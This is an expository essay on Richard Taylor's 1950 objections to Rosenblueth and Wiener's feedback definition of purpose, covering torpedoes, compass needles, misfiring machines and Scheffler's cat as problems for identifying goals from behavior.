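# Richard Taylor's 1950 objections to the feedback definition of purpose, and Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply

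## What did the cyberneticians say purpose was, and how did the dispute begin?

In October 1950 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed three consecutive papers on what it means for something to have a purpose. In the first, Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, attacked a definition of purpose that three scientists had published in the same journal in January 1943. Two of them, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, replied in the second paper, and Taylor answered them in the third. The scientists had defined purpose by what an observer can see an object do, so a homing torpedo, a cat chasing a mouse and a person lifting a glass of water all counted as purposeful in the same sense. According to Malapi-Nelson's summary in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), Taylor objected that their "teleology" only superficially resembled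 the notion philosophers had long used under that name.

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. For example, the heart beats in order to move the blood, and the cat crouches in order to catch the mouse. Aristotle took such explanations seriously, but by the 1940s scientists distrusted them, chiefly because they seemed to make a later event (the catch) the cause of an earlier one (the crouch). In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to recover purpose without backward causes, because they thought scientists had thrown out a useful idea together with a bad one. Julian Bigelow, an engineer and Wiener's partner in war research, did not sign the 1950 reply.

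The exchange runs from page 310 to page 332 of the journal's volume 17, number 4. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) comes first, followed by Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) at page 318 and Taylor's rejoinder at page 327. Wiener sat on the journal's advisory board, though the printed list misspells his name as "Weiner".

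Taylor attacked a seven-page essay that was more than seven years old because, he wrote in his opening paragraph, its suggestions had acquired a significance that was not wholly apparent in 1943. A new approach to certain scientific problems, loosely called cybernetics, had arisen, and the essay's writers were among its leading spokesmen. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) was finding readers inside and outside the sciences. In it, Wiener called the essay "a statement of program for a large body of experimental work". Taylor quoted the passage and concluded that the essay deserved an examination. Later readers agreed that the essay was important, whether or not they accepted its argument. The anthropologist Margaret Mead called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, observes that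 within twenty-five years philosophers working on explanation and teleology regarded it as a classic.

Rosenblueth and Wiener began their reply by listing what Taylor had criticized: the criteria that separate purposeful from purposeless behavior, the definition of behavior itself, their concept of the vague as opposed to the general, their use of the word "correlation", and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. They complained that there was little if anything in the original paper "to which he does not emphatically object".

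### From anti-aircraft fire to a theory of purpose

The feedback definition of purpose came out of work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Early in the Second World War, these guns coped reasonably well with heavy bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but badly with the fighter planes that escorted them. By Malapi-Nelson's figures, a shell took up to twenty seconds to reach the target's height, and in that time the target moved two miles. The gunner therefore had to aim at where the plane would be. Wiener and Bigelow worked on the anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to compute that position from the plane's path so far. Because a human gun-pointer followed the target and a human pilot flew it, Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical account of how a person steers toward something.

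The cyberneticians settled on feedback as their account of purpose, which Wiener illustrates with the act of picking up a pencil. Someone who does this does not command one muscle after another, and few people know which muscles are involved. The person wills to pick the pencil up, and the motion then proceeds so that "the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up" shrinks at each stage. The nervous system therefore needs continuous information about how much remains, either from sight or from the sense of where the limbs are. Patients who have lost that sense to syphilis of the nervous system cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or something else compensates.

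Correcting an error too strongly does as much harm as correcting it too weakly. If a ship's steering engine responds too strongly, it swings the rudder past the mark, then even further back, until the mechanism breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any patient behaves like that when reaching for an object. He immediately described purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. The three took this as confirmation of their hypothesis about voluntary activity and wrote the essay. The tremor is good evidence that feedback guides a hand toward a glass, but Taylor was interested in the separate question of whether having a purpose *consists* in anything of that sort.

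### The definitions of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by choosing to study objects behavioristically. They examine an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object. They leave out the object's inner structure. The alternative, which they call the functional method, examines that structure and treats the surroundings as more or less incidental.

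They preferred the first because machines and organisms show the same broad kinds of behavior, even though they differ deeply inside. A television receiver, for example, works like a retina with a single cone, which scans the picture point by point at about 20 million signals a second, while a human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. A definition of purpose in terms of behavior can cover both torpedoes and cats. Nahas finds the idea of identifying purpose from behavior earlier, in the Harvard philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt, whom Wiener had known as a student, though Nahas describes the evidence that they influenced the cyberneticians as limited and circumstantial.

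Under this method, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor points out in a footnote that, by this definition, even a perfectly static object "behaves" if other objects move around it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues admit that so broad a term would be useless unless adjectives narrowed it. They introduce the adjectives in pairs, and at each step they keep the class that interests them and set the other aside.

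They first divide behavior by the source of its energy. Behavior is active when the object itself supplies the energy in its output. It is passive when all that energy comes directly from the input, as when somebody throws an object, or when the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does. In 1943 they allowed only active behavior to count as purposeful, but Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950.

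Active behavior is either purposeful or purposeless (random). Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object has come into a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event. The behavior reaches its final condition when the torpedo touches the hull, or the glass touches the lips. A goal in this sense is a relation between two things in the world, and its definition does not mention thoughts or wishes. The paper does not define "correlation". Taylor noticed that it uses the word only once, and he took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading the word excludes very little, since every object stands in some relationship to every other.

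Rosenblueth and colleagues reject as untenable the view that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel precisely for its purposelessness. They make a clock with a purpose in mind, but the clock is not itself purposeful, because its running, though orderly, does not head toward a specific final condition. People use a gun for definite purposes, but attaining a goal is not intrinsic to its performance, since they can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful", and engineers had coined the word *servomechanism* for such machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues thus distinguish a purpose that a maker or user gives a thing from one that belongs to the thing's own performance. Nahas thinks they could not make sense of this distinction, because whatever purpose a machine has depends on the agent who makes and uses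 it.

The next pair of adjectives concerns feedback, a word engineers used in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a device's output returns to it as input. This happens in certain electrical amplifiers, where the feedback is positive, meaning that it adds to the input signal without correcting anything. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" adopts the narrower sense, in which an object's behavior is controlled by its error, the gap between its present state and the goal. This feedback is called negative because signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise carry the object past it.

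Suppose a torpedo points 8 degrees away from its target and each correction halves the error. The error falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2, 1, and on toward zero. If a wave knocks the torpedo back to an error of 6 degrees, the corrections reduce that to 3, then 1.5. Such a machine looks as if it has a goal in large part because it corrects errors the same way whatever caused them.

The same arithmetic applies to the tremor. If each correction is *k* times the error *e*, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*, which shrinks toward zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1.5 the torpedo overshoots every time, but the error still shrinks: 8, −4, 2, −1. At *k* = 2.5 each correction produces a larger error in the opposite direction: 8, −12, 18, −27. A machine in this condition misses its goal, as does the cerebellar patient, whose hand shakes more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water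 spills.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behavior teleological when it is controlled by negative feedback. They divide teleological behavior further by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without predicting anything. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order prediction. Shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. This scale of prediction was the part of their scheme that they hoped would lead to experiments.

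Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also describe purposeful behavior without feedback, in which no signals from the goal modify the object's activity during the behavior. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles before the strike is over. Their other example is a machine set to run into a luminous object, although the machine may be insensitive to light.

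Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow restricted the word "teleological" to the control of error, hoping to free it from its old association with final causes. They even said that purposefulness, as they defined it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is a strange claim, since a torpedo's errors plainly cause its rudder to turn. Nahas considers three explanations. They may have had in mind causation that runs in a circle, from output back to input. They may have thought of purpose as a useful description that explains nothing. Or they may have assigned causes to the functional method and purposes to the behavioristic one, in which case calling a goal a cause that works backward in time would confuse two ways of studying a thing. Nahas prefers the last explanation, and the essay's closing sentence supports it by contrasting causality, as a functional relationship, with teleology,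 as a matter of behavior.

### Is feedback part of the definition?

After defining negative feedback, Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back". They reason that an object cannot attain a goal unless some signals from the goal direct it at some time. The next sentence introduces behavior without feedback, which they have just listed as a class of purposeful behavior. Taken at face value, these statements conflict, because if purpose requires negative feedback, the class that the snake is supposed to illustrate must be empty.

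Nahas suggests that the word "feedback" has changed its meaning. On this reading, purposeful behavior in general needs a signal from the goal only to start the movement, whereas teleological behavior needs signals that keep correcting it. The phrase "at some time" fits this reading, and so does the example of the snake, which presumably sees the frog before it strikes. But a single glimpse that sets off a strike is not control by error as the paper had defined it a few lines earlier. The reading also doesn't fit the other example, a machine that cannot detect light, because the machine never gets a signal from the lamp. Only the person who aimed it did. It is also hard to see how this machine differs from a gun aimed at the lamp, and the paper had listed the gun among things without a purpose of their own.

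Another weakness in the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". Strictly, the definition of purposeful behavior does not mention feedback. It requires only that the behavior can be interpreted as directed to a goal, without specifying who interprets it or by what rule. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", and they defend the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. When a person decides to drink, they argue, the purpose is a physiological fact and not an arbitrary interpretation. The person selects the purpose and the movements follow automatically, while an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces a movement without a purpose. This is plausible enough about people, but it places the purpose inside the organism, which their behavioristic method was meant to leave unexamined,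 and it supplies no rule for interpreting the behavior of a torpedo.

Two terms from logic help keep the possible readings apart. A condition is *necessary* for being a certain kind of thing if everything of that kind must meet it, as every bachelor must be unmarried. A condition is *sufficient* if meeting it is enough to make something that kind of thing. Being a poodle is sufficient for being a dog, but it isn't necessary, because there are also terriers. A definition normally gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

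By the essay's official definition, active behavior is purposeful if and only if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. The sentence about what purpose "requires" also makes negative feedback a necessary condition. The last page describes teleological behavior as "synonymous with behavior controlled by negative feed-back". Since teleological behavior is defined as a kind of purposeful behavior, anything controlled by negative feedback is purposeful, which makes feedback a sufficient condition too. A reader could cite the text for either the view that purpose is negative feedback or the view that feedback distinguishes one kind of purpose.

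Taylor understood the paper's terminology. He remarks in a note that calling purposeful objects teleological may look redundant, and explains that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the adjective for those controlled by negative feedback. His paraphrase of negative feedback is looser than the original. An object is under such control, he writes, when the effects of its behavior act back on it indirectly "to oppose whatever it is doing". The paper defines the feedback in terms of error with reference to a goal, which Taylor's paraphrase omits. The omission matters because feedback defined by reference to a goal can hardly explain what a goal is, since one has to know the goal before one can measure the error. Without that reference, feedback is an ordinary physical relation, found in a great many things that nobody would credit with a purpose.

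The definition can be read as saying that behavior is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, or if it is guided by feedback. To refute either reading, Taylor would need an example that meets the condition but has no purpose. If the definition instead means that purpose requires feedback, he would need an example of a purposeful act that isn't directed by signals from its goal.

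## Does the definition count things that have no purpose?

Taylor gave examples of ordinary accidents that meet the 1943 definition but plainly have no purpose. In one, a clock runs for many years and then breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. In another, a brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by. The historian Peter Galison recounts both examples in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994), long extracts of which appear on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022). By Galison's account, Taylor thought the definition was so broad that it ruled out nothing, and so empty that it had no overlap with any common meaning of "purposeful".

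With the clock, Taylor was answering Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had used one as their example of an orderly machine without a purpose because there is no specific final condition "toward which the movement of the clock strives". Taylor gave his clock a final condition. It stops just as the year turns, so it reaches a definite correlation in time with another event. The brick reaches a definite correlation in space. Replying that the clock was not heading for midnight requires a notion of aiming that the definition does not contain. The 1943 sentence brings that notion in through the verb "strives", which already means having an aim.

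The word "behavior" excludes nothing, since by Taylor's note about static objects even a lamp post behaves whenever a car drives past it. The definition therefore relies on the word "purposeful" to exclude things that have no purpose, and the meaning of that word depends on the phrases "correlation" and "may be interpreted".

Taylor distinguished a loose sense of "correlation", which covers any mutual relationship, from a strict one, which requires a constant relationship between *kinds* of things, as when people speak of mental states being correlated with brain processes. He added that the strict sense would not alter the 1943 paper's argument. It would weaken his own, however. A single clock stopping once at midnight is not a constant relationship between kinds of things. A thousand old clocks will break down at all hours, whereas most of a thousand homing torpedoes should reach their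 ships. The strict sense rules out the clock and the brick as counterexamples, but not a compass needle, which comes to rest pointing north every time.

The phrase "may be interpreted" caused more trouble. A clock due to break down during an ordinary year could do so in any of 525,600 minutes. Midnight on New Year's Eve looks like a goal only because people already attach importance to it. Someone with a different calendar would pick out a different minute, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one observer to another. The wording is also inconsistent. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behavior purposeful if it *may be* interpreted as directed to a goal, and purposeless if it *is not* interpreted that way. If nobody has ever seen a goal in the brick's fall, but somebody could, the fall is both purposeful and purposeless.

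Taylor and the scientists also disagreed about whether the definition was vague or too general. A word is vague if it leaves borderline cases unsettled, as "bald" does, and general if it covers many kinds of things, as "furniture" does. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) states that its definition is vague, which is the lesser fault. A vague definition would leave a reader unsure whether the brick is purposeful, but on Taylor's reading the definition clearly includes the brick, along with everything else that ends up somewhere.

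The 1943 scheme does exclude the falling brick, because it requires purposeful behavior to be active, and a brick does not power its own fall. Gravity pulls it down, much as an arm propels a thrown stone. An active object may store energy that came from elsewhere, but the energy the bricklayer stored by lifting the brick belongs to the brick and the Earth together, and the brick has no means of holding it back or releasing it. The clock is a better counterexample because its own spring drives it.

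### Feedback without purpose

The clock does not correct any errors, so a defender of the 1943 paper could concede that example and rely on feedback instead. On this view, a thing has a purpose if its error controls its behavior. Taylor rejected this too. Galison reports that Taylor imagined a missile that travels along a taut wire attached to its target. Few people would say that this missile seeks anything. Yet if the target moves, the wire moves with it and the missile still arrives, and if the wind pushes the missile sideways, the wire pulls it back. Taylor saw no important difference between this and radar guidance, and he concluded that "target-seeking missile" is a metaphor.

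The two missiles differ physically. A radar-guided missile receives a faint echo from the target, and its own machinery uses the echo to turn the fins. The echo carries information about the error but is far too weak to push the missile. The wire supplies the sideways force itself, so in the 1943 paper's terms the missile on the wire is steered passively, even if it has a motor and therefore flies actively. Engineers have good reason to care about this difference, because a weak signal can guide a powerful machine from miles away. It is less clear why replacing a strong pull with a weak signal should give the missile a purpose.

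Rosenblueth and Wiener gave their own example, which Cziko places at the head of the chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. But they said the car had a clear purpose before asking what was steering it. Taylor could agree that the two cars move in exactly the same way and still hold that people call the driverless one purposeful only by comparison with the one with a driver.

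Taylor did not deny that scientists may define a word as they please. He compared the new definition of purpose to a decision to use the plus sign for multiplication, and called the result "entirely correct, but scarcely significant". Someone who adopts that rule can write 3 + 4 = 12 without making a mistake, but has discovered nothing about addition. (The two operations happen to agree on 2 and 2, as feedback and purpose happen to agree on the cat and the mouse.)

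This comparison is a little unfair. Physicists define "work" so that a person standing still with a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and that definition has helped physics. The 1943 paper also offered a new hypothesis about what the cerebellum does. But that hypothesis came from the idea of negative feedback, and it would have been just as good if nobody had called feedback a kind of purpose.

In his rejoinder, Taylor cited a precedent, the psychologist Stevenson Smith's 1914 essay "Regulation in Behavior", which was full of the phenomena that the cyberneticians called teleological. Taylor remarked that Smith never connected them with purpose and described them simply as cases of auto-adjustment. In *Experiments in Educability*, a thesis abstract that opens with an essay also titled "Regulation in Behavior", Smith lists several such machines. A floating ball switches off a pump when the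 tank is full. When a gust rolls an aeroplane, a pendulum swings to one side and releases air pressure that tilts the wing tip and levels the craft. In an electric sterilizer, a plug of soft metal melts if the water runs out and breaks the circuit.

Smith finds the same pattern where nobody has designed anything. A boat that rolls in a heavy sea rights itself because gravity has more leverage on it the further it tilts. A log jam in a river brings about its own removal. Smith calls this *negative regulation*, in which a deviation from stability causes the change that restores it. This is close to negative feedback as Taylor paraphrased it, though Smith measures deviation from a stable state, while Rosenblueth and colleagues measure error from a goal.

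Smith also noticed that a thing can stay stable without any such loop. Walking uses up a crayfish's oxygen but also replenishes it, because the legs move the gills. The walking causes both the shortage and the correction, rather than the shortage causing the correction. Someone who saw only that the oxygen held steady might well suppose that an error was controlling it.

Taylor's description slightly oversimplifies Smith's essay, at least as printed in the thesis. Smith begins with a statistical report, which he does not vouch for, that young mothers bear mostly girls. If so, a shortage of women would lead girls to marry younger and bear more daughters, and Smith writes that the purpose this process serves "is clear". He also counts both a squirrel storing food and a prospector digging for gold as forms of regulation, so his list includes at least one act that anybody would call purposeful.

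Still, a purpose that a process serves is a benefit to something, here a population short of women, and not an aim of the process itself. Smith describes his pumps, boats and rivers without giving them any aims, which shows that one can describe self-correction quite fully without mentioning purpose. This doesn't prove that self-correction isn't purpose, since a chemist could describe a clear liquid at length without calling it water, and it might still be water. But the cyberneticians then need a reason for calling self-correction purpose that doesn't apply equally to the boat.

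### The compass and the weighted wheel

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counted only active behavior as purposeful. This ruled out a rolling boat, whose behavior is passive because gravity and the sea supply the energy that moves it. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this condition in 1950.

Taylor had asked whether a roulette wheel, the 1943 paper's model of a machine built for purposelessness, would become purposeful if somebody fixed a lead weight to its rim. If such a wheel spins upright or at a tilt, it tends to stop with the weight at the lowest point. Under the 1943 scheme, Rosenblueth and Wiener could have answered that the wheel is passive and so has no purpose. Instead, as Nahas notes, they revised their classification to allow passive purposeful behavior, and they included both the weighted roulette and the magnetic compass. In Galison's account, they insisted that these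 differ from guided missiles because missiles are active. After the revision, a thing no longer had to be active to be purposeful, and the distinction between active and passive only separated kinds of purposeful things.

The change has some merit, because whether something is directed to a goal surely does not depend on where it gets its energy. The 1943 paper had classed soaring flight as passive, so a hawk gliding toward its prey on a rising current would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. A yacht sailing to harbor would have none either, however carefully the crew steered it.

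But the energy condition was also what separated a torpedo from a compass needle. Suppose someone turns the needle by an angle θ away from north. The Earth's magnetic field then exerts a turning force on it, which physicists write as

τ = −*mB* sin θ,

where *m* is the strength of the needle's magnetism and *B* is the strength of the field's horizontal part. The minus sign means that the force acts to reduce the angle. At 30 degrees it is half as strong as at 90, because the sine of 30 degrees is one half. Friction gradually stops the swinging, and the needle comes to rest pointing north.

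A compass needle swinging back to north looks much like a torpedo turning back toward its target ship. The needle has a final condition in which it stands in a definite spatial relation to the Earth's field, and it reaches that condition whichever way someone turns it. But the energy for its return comes from the person who turned it. Turning the needle away from north by an angle θ takes work equal to *mB*(1 − cos θ), and the return uses exactly that amount. A torpedo knocked off course by a wave uses its own energy to turn back.

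Once the source of the energy no longer matters, the brick is a counterexample again, because it too ends in a definite spatial relation to another object and its passivity no longer disqualifies it. Smith's boat and a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also meet the definition. The concession makes Taylor's objection stronger than it was against the original paper. To exclude the brick, Rosenblueth and Wiener would have to say that nobody may interpret its fall as directed to a goal, but Taylor had complained that such interpretation is arbitrary.

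They also appealed to the direction of time. Galison reports their claim that the physics of self-regulating systems is utterly different from that of bricks and clocks, since one is reversible in time and the other is not. He assigns the reversible physics to self-regulating systems, but he probably has the two the wrong way round. His own example, the anti-aircraft predictor, forecasts a plane's position from its past flight and so depends on the difference between past and future. Wiener had also written in *Cybernetics*, in a line Nahas quotes, that modern automata share "Bergsonian time" with living things. The philosopher Henri Bergson held that time as living things experience it cannot run backward.

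One can calculate the fall of a brick equally well forward or backward in time, at least in the ideal case. After two seconds of free fall from rest, the brick moves at about 20 meters per second, and from that speed one can work out that it began to fall two seconds earlier. Ralph Barton Perry considered laws of this kind in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), along with the suggestion that mechanism and purpose differ only in the direction in which one reads them.

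But the direction of time does not separate things that have a purpose from things that don't. A real brick hits the pavement and stays there, which is irreversible. A compass needle also needs an irreversible process to reach its final condition, because without friction it would swing back and forth across north forever. If irreversibility is a mark of purpose, the needle has that mark as much as the torpedo does.

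Rosenblueth and Wiener would have done better to make a smaller concession, using a distinction from the 1943 paper. That paper classed as passive both objects that outside energy simply moves, such as a thrown stone, and objects that control outside energy, such as a soaring bird. Of these, they could have counted only the second kind as purposeful. This would have included the hawk and the yacht but excluded the brick and the compass needle, because they control nothing. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have had to explain what "control" means without referring to a goal, which is not easy, but they could have answered no to Taylor's question about the lead weight.

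## How can an observer tell what a machine's goal is, especially when it misfires?

Even if we grant that a torpedo has a goal, we still have to determine which goal it has. In his first paper, Taylor suggested that it is hard to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he returned to the point in his rejoinder.

If a machine's goal is whatever final condition it reaches, it can never miss its goal. Even a torpedo that sinks to the seabed would have reached its goal. If the goal is instead the condition the designer had in mind, the torpedo can miss, but the purpose is the designer's. The torpedo then has a purpose only as a gun does, from the people who make or use it.

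Taylor seems to have thought that Rosenblueth and Wiener's description of a goal would oblige them to accept as a goal any condition a machine happens to reach. He cited "Mechanical and Teleological Causation" (1935) by the British psychologist and philosopher C. A. Mace. According to Taylor, Mace argued cogently that one can plausibly select any actual result of a seemingly purposeful process as its end. A river, for instance, reaches the sea, deepens its valley and builds a delta, and an observer could call any of these its goal. If every result qualifies as a goal, the observer has to choose among them. Taylor also referred readers to "Teleology and Causality" (1949) by the American philosopher Y. H. Krikorian, which discusses the same problem.

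### One torpedo and five goals

Suppose a submarine crew fires a sound-guided torpedo at a tanker. A ferry with louder propellers crosses its path, and the torpedo turns, strikes the ferry and explodes. An observer could propose at least five goals: reaching the tanker, reaching the ferry, reaching any hull, reaching the strongest source of sound, or exploding.

This single run fits all five possible goals. The torpedo reached the ferry, a hull, the strongest sound and its own explosion. It did not reach the tanker, but an observer who allows for misfires can't rule the tanker out for that reason. The crew could say which ship they meant, but asking them would bring in the human purposes that Taylor had in mind.

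Rosenblueth and Wiener could not let the crew decide what the machine's goal was, because they required an observer to recognize purpose "from the nature of the act" (quoted in Nahas), without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. They also denied that a designer's intention determines a machine's goal, so a weapon's makers can be wrong about its goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their example of a weapon that is organized to kill innocent victims, contrary to what its designer intended.

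Tugby points out that an intention is itself a kind of purpose, so a theory that derives a machine's goal from its designer's intention explains one purpose by another. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to explain what purpose is, in people as well as in machines, so they had a good theoretical reason to leave designers out.

Rosenblueth and Wiener proposed experiments instead. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) cites their reply for the idea that an observer can test a supposed goal by placing the system in different situations. If the system changes its outward behavior to reach the same condition each time, the observer has evidence that this condition is the goal, and can confirm it with further tests.

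The table shows what such tests would do to the list of goals, assuming the torpedo works normally.

| Trial | What the torpedo does | What the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry turns away during the run | Turns after the ferry | A fixed course set at launch |
| The tanker runs its engines harder than the ferry | Strikes the tanker | The ferry as the goal |
| A loud trawler takes the ferry's place beside a quiet tanker | Strikes the trawler | The tanker as the goal |
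| All the ships drift silently while a loudspeaker hangs from a buoy | Heads for the loudspeaker | Any hull as the goal |
| A silent barge, solid enough to set off the fuse, lies nearer than the loudspeaker | Passes the barge | Its own explosion as the goal |

The observer would have learned little from moving the target once, since a torpedo that follows the ferry might be following that ferry, a hull or a noise. The observer has to separate things that usually go together, such as ships and the sound of propellers. After the five trials, the only remaining candidate for the goal is the strongest source of sound. This is a success for Rosenblueth and Wiener, because the trials distinguish between goals that were equally plausible after a single run, and the observer's preferences do not affect the results.

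In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that homed on sound. If such a torpedo's goal is the strongest sound, then it reaches its goal when it reaches the noisemaker, and the decoy has not fooled it. People naturally say that the decoy fools the torpedo, but this gives the torpedo the goal of hitting a ship, which was the goal of the navy that fired it. The trials do find a goal, but it isn't the one people usually have in mind when they say that a torpedo seeks its target.

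The trials also fail to rule out some subtler alternatives. The torpedo might have an underwater microphone on each side and turn toward whichever picks up more sound until the two readings match. Every result in the table would then fit the goal of equal readings as well as the goal of reaching a source of sound. The observer could fix a small loudspeaker beside each microphone and play the same noise through both, loudly enough to drown out everything else. The torpedo would then run straight past every ship. One observer could conclude that its goal was equal readings all along, while another could say that the experiment had cut it off from its real goal. Equal readings would also be an awkward goal for the 1943 paper, because they relate two parts of the torpedo to each other rather than the torpedo to something else.

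### Occasional failure and systematic failure

Repeated trials answer part of the objection about misfires. Suppose the torpedo reaches the loudspeaker on nineteen runs and its battery dies on the twentieth. The observer can say that the twentieth run failed, because the other nineteen show what condition the torpedo's behavior tends toward. The observer doesn't have to treat whatever the torpedo reaches on a given run as its goal, or ask the designer what the goal was.

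A machine's goal is harder to identify if the machine always fails. Tugby calls this the problem of failure and quotes the philosopher Lowell Nissen's complaint against theories that identify goals by past success: "No provision is made for failing to realize the goal-state". Tugby asks what distinguishes a system that has a goal but never reaches it from one that has no goal.

The machine that corrects its errors too strongly fails in this way, since it never settles on its target. An observer can still locate the target by finding the condition in which the machine would stop correcting. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine turns by −20 degrees when the error is 8 degrees, and by 30 degrees when the error is −12 degrees. A straight line through those two points gives a correction of zero at an error of zero, which is where the target lies.

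This method fails when the machine corrects toward the wrong place. Suppose a factory wires its torpedoes badly, so that they steer for a point ten meters behind a ship. If *d* is the distance behind the ship at which the torpedo's present course would take it, and each correction halves the gap, then

*d*(next) = *d* − ½(*d* − 10).

A torpedo that starts on a course 90 meters behind the ship corrects to 50 meters, then 30, 20 and 15, approaching 10. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too and again approaches 10 meters. It stops correcting only when its course would narrowly miss the ship.

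Suppose a second factory builds practice torpedoes designed to pass ten meters behind a ship, so that crews can train without sinking anything. The two factories' torpedoes could be identical, and they would then behave identically in every trial. People would say that the first factory's torpedoes miss their target and that the second factory's work perfectly. Repeated trials and inspection of the machines could not justify this distinction, because it depends entirely on what the makers wanted.

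Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that both torpedoes have the same goal, a near miss, and that the first factory failed to build a machine with the goal it wanted. This reply is consistent and fits their example of the weapon that kills innocent people, but it implies that a machine cannot aim at one thing while steadily steering for another. To call the first factory's torpedo a failure, they would have to judge it by its makers' purpose, not its own. As Nahas notes, the philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.

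The same problem arises with living things, which have no makers. Tugby describes an example from Ehring, a critic of such theories, in which a bird of prey systematically misses and usually only wounds its victims. The bird's goal is by hypothesis to kill, but judging by what it regularly achieves, an observer would conclude that its goal is to wound. The observer could look for further evidence, such as whether the bird chases the wounded animal or goes hungry afterward. There is no such evidence for the torpedo, because it doesn't need the ship for anything afterward.

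### Scheffler's cat

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher at Harvard, generalized the problem in his essay "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and returned to it in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). He called it the difficulty of multiple goals. In the passage that Tugby discusses, Scheffler's immediate target was the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who identified goals by the way behavior reaches the same result through different chains of causes. Such a theory has trouble with behavior that never reaches its goal. Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the chain of causes actually reach the goal, but then many goals fit the same behavior.

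Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. (If there is no mouse at all, the cat has a goal that does not exist, which is a separate difficulty.)

If a mouse is a goal of the cat's crouching because the cat would pounce if one appeared, then cream is a goal too. Scheffler observed that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared within range. For each suitable set of imagined circumstances, he wrote, the cat's present behavior "determines a cream-attaining causal chain".

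Rosenblueth and Wiener's trials would not obviously help. An experimenter could put out a mouse and a bowl of cream and see which the cat chose, but that would show only what the cat prefers, which may not be its goal. A woman waiting for a bus may accept a lift from a passing friend because she prefers it, even though she was waiting for the bus.

A defender of the behavioral approach can give a better answer by looking at what the behavior makes more likely. Crouching silently beside a mousehole improves the cat's chances of catching a mouse but not its chances of finding cream. If the cat crouches only at holes that smell of mice, the evidence that it is after mice is stronger. This counts against cream as the goal, but it does not rule out every alternative. The cat may be after any small animal, or it may want something to chase and have no interest in catching it. The answer also fails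 for people who use methods that do not work. Someone who dances to bring rain has rain as a goal, although dancing does not make rain more likely.

The remedy can also miss a goal the cat does have. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would offer it salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out. Yet until that moment the cat was waiting for a mouse.

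One could add the condition that nothing gets in the way. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered such conditions in 1976, and Tugby explains why they are hard to state. A list of everything that might interfere would never end. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition becomes empty, because the claim is then only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which one could also say of a sleeping cat or a brick.

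### Uncertain goals and goals that depend on the observer

Taylor's argument and Scheffler's cat can support two different claims, although they are easy to treat as the same objection. One is that the evidence leaves an observer unsure what the goal is. The other is that there is no fact about the goal apart from the observer's interests. If the first is right, the goal is like a coin under a cup, which shows heads or tails even if nobody can see it. If the second is right, the goal is like the Big Dipper, which is a ladle or a plough depending on what people choose to see in its stars.

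The story of the cat, as Scheffler tells it, supports the claim about evidence, because it assumes that the cat is after a mouse and shows that the cat's behavior does not reveal this. A person may well know his own purpose. Taylor remarks in his rejoinder that an agent need not observe his own behavior to find out what his purpose is. The woman at the bus stop knows what she is waiting for, so only the people watching her may be uncertain.

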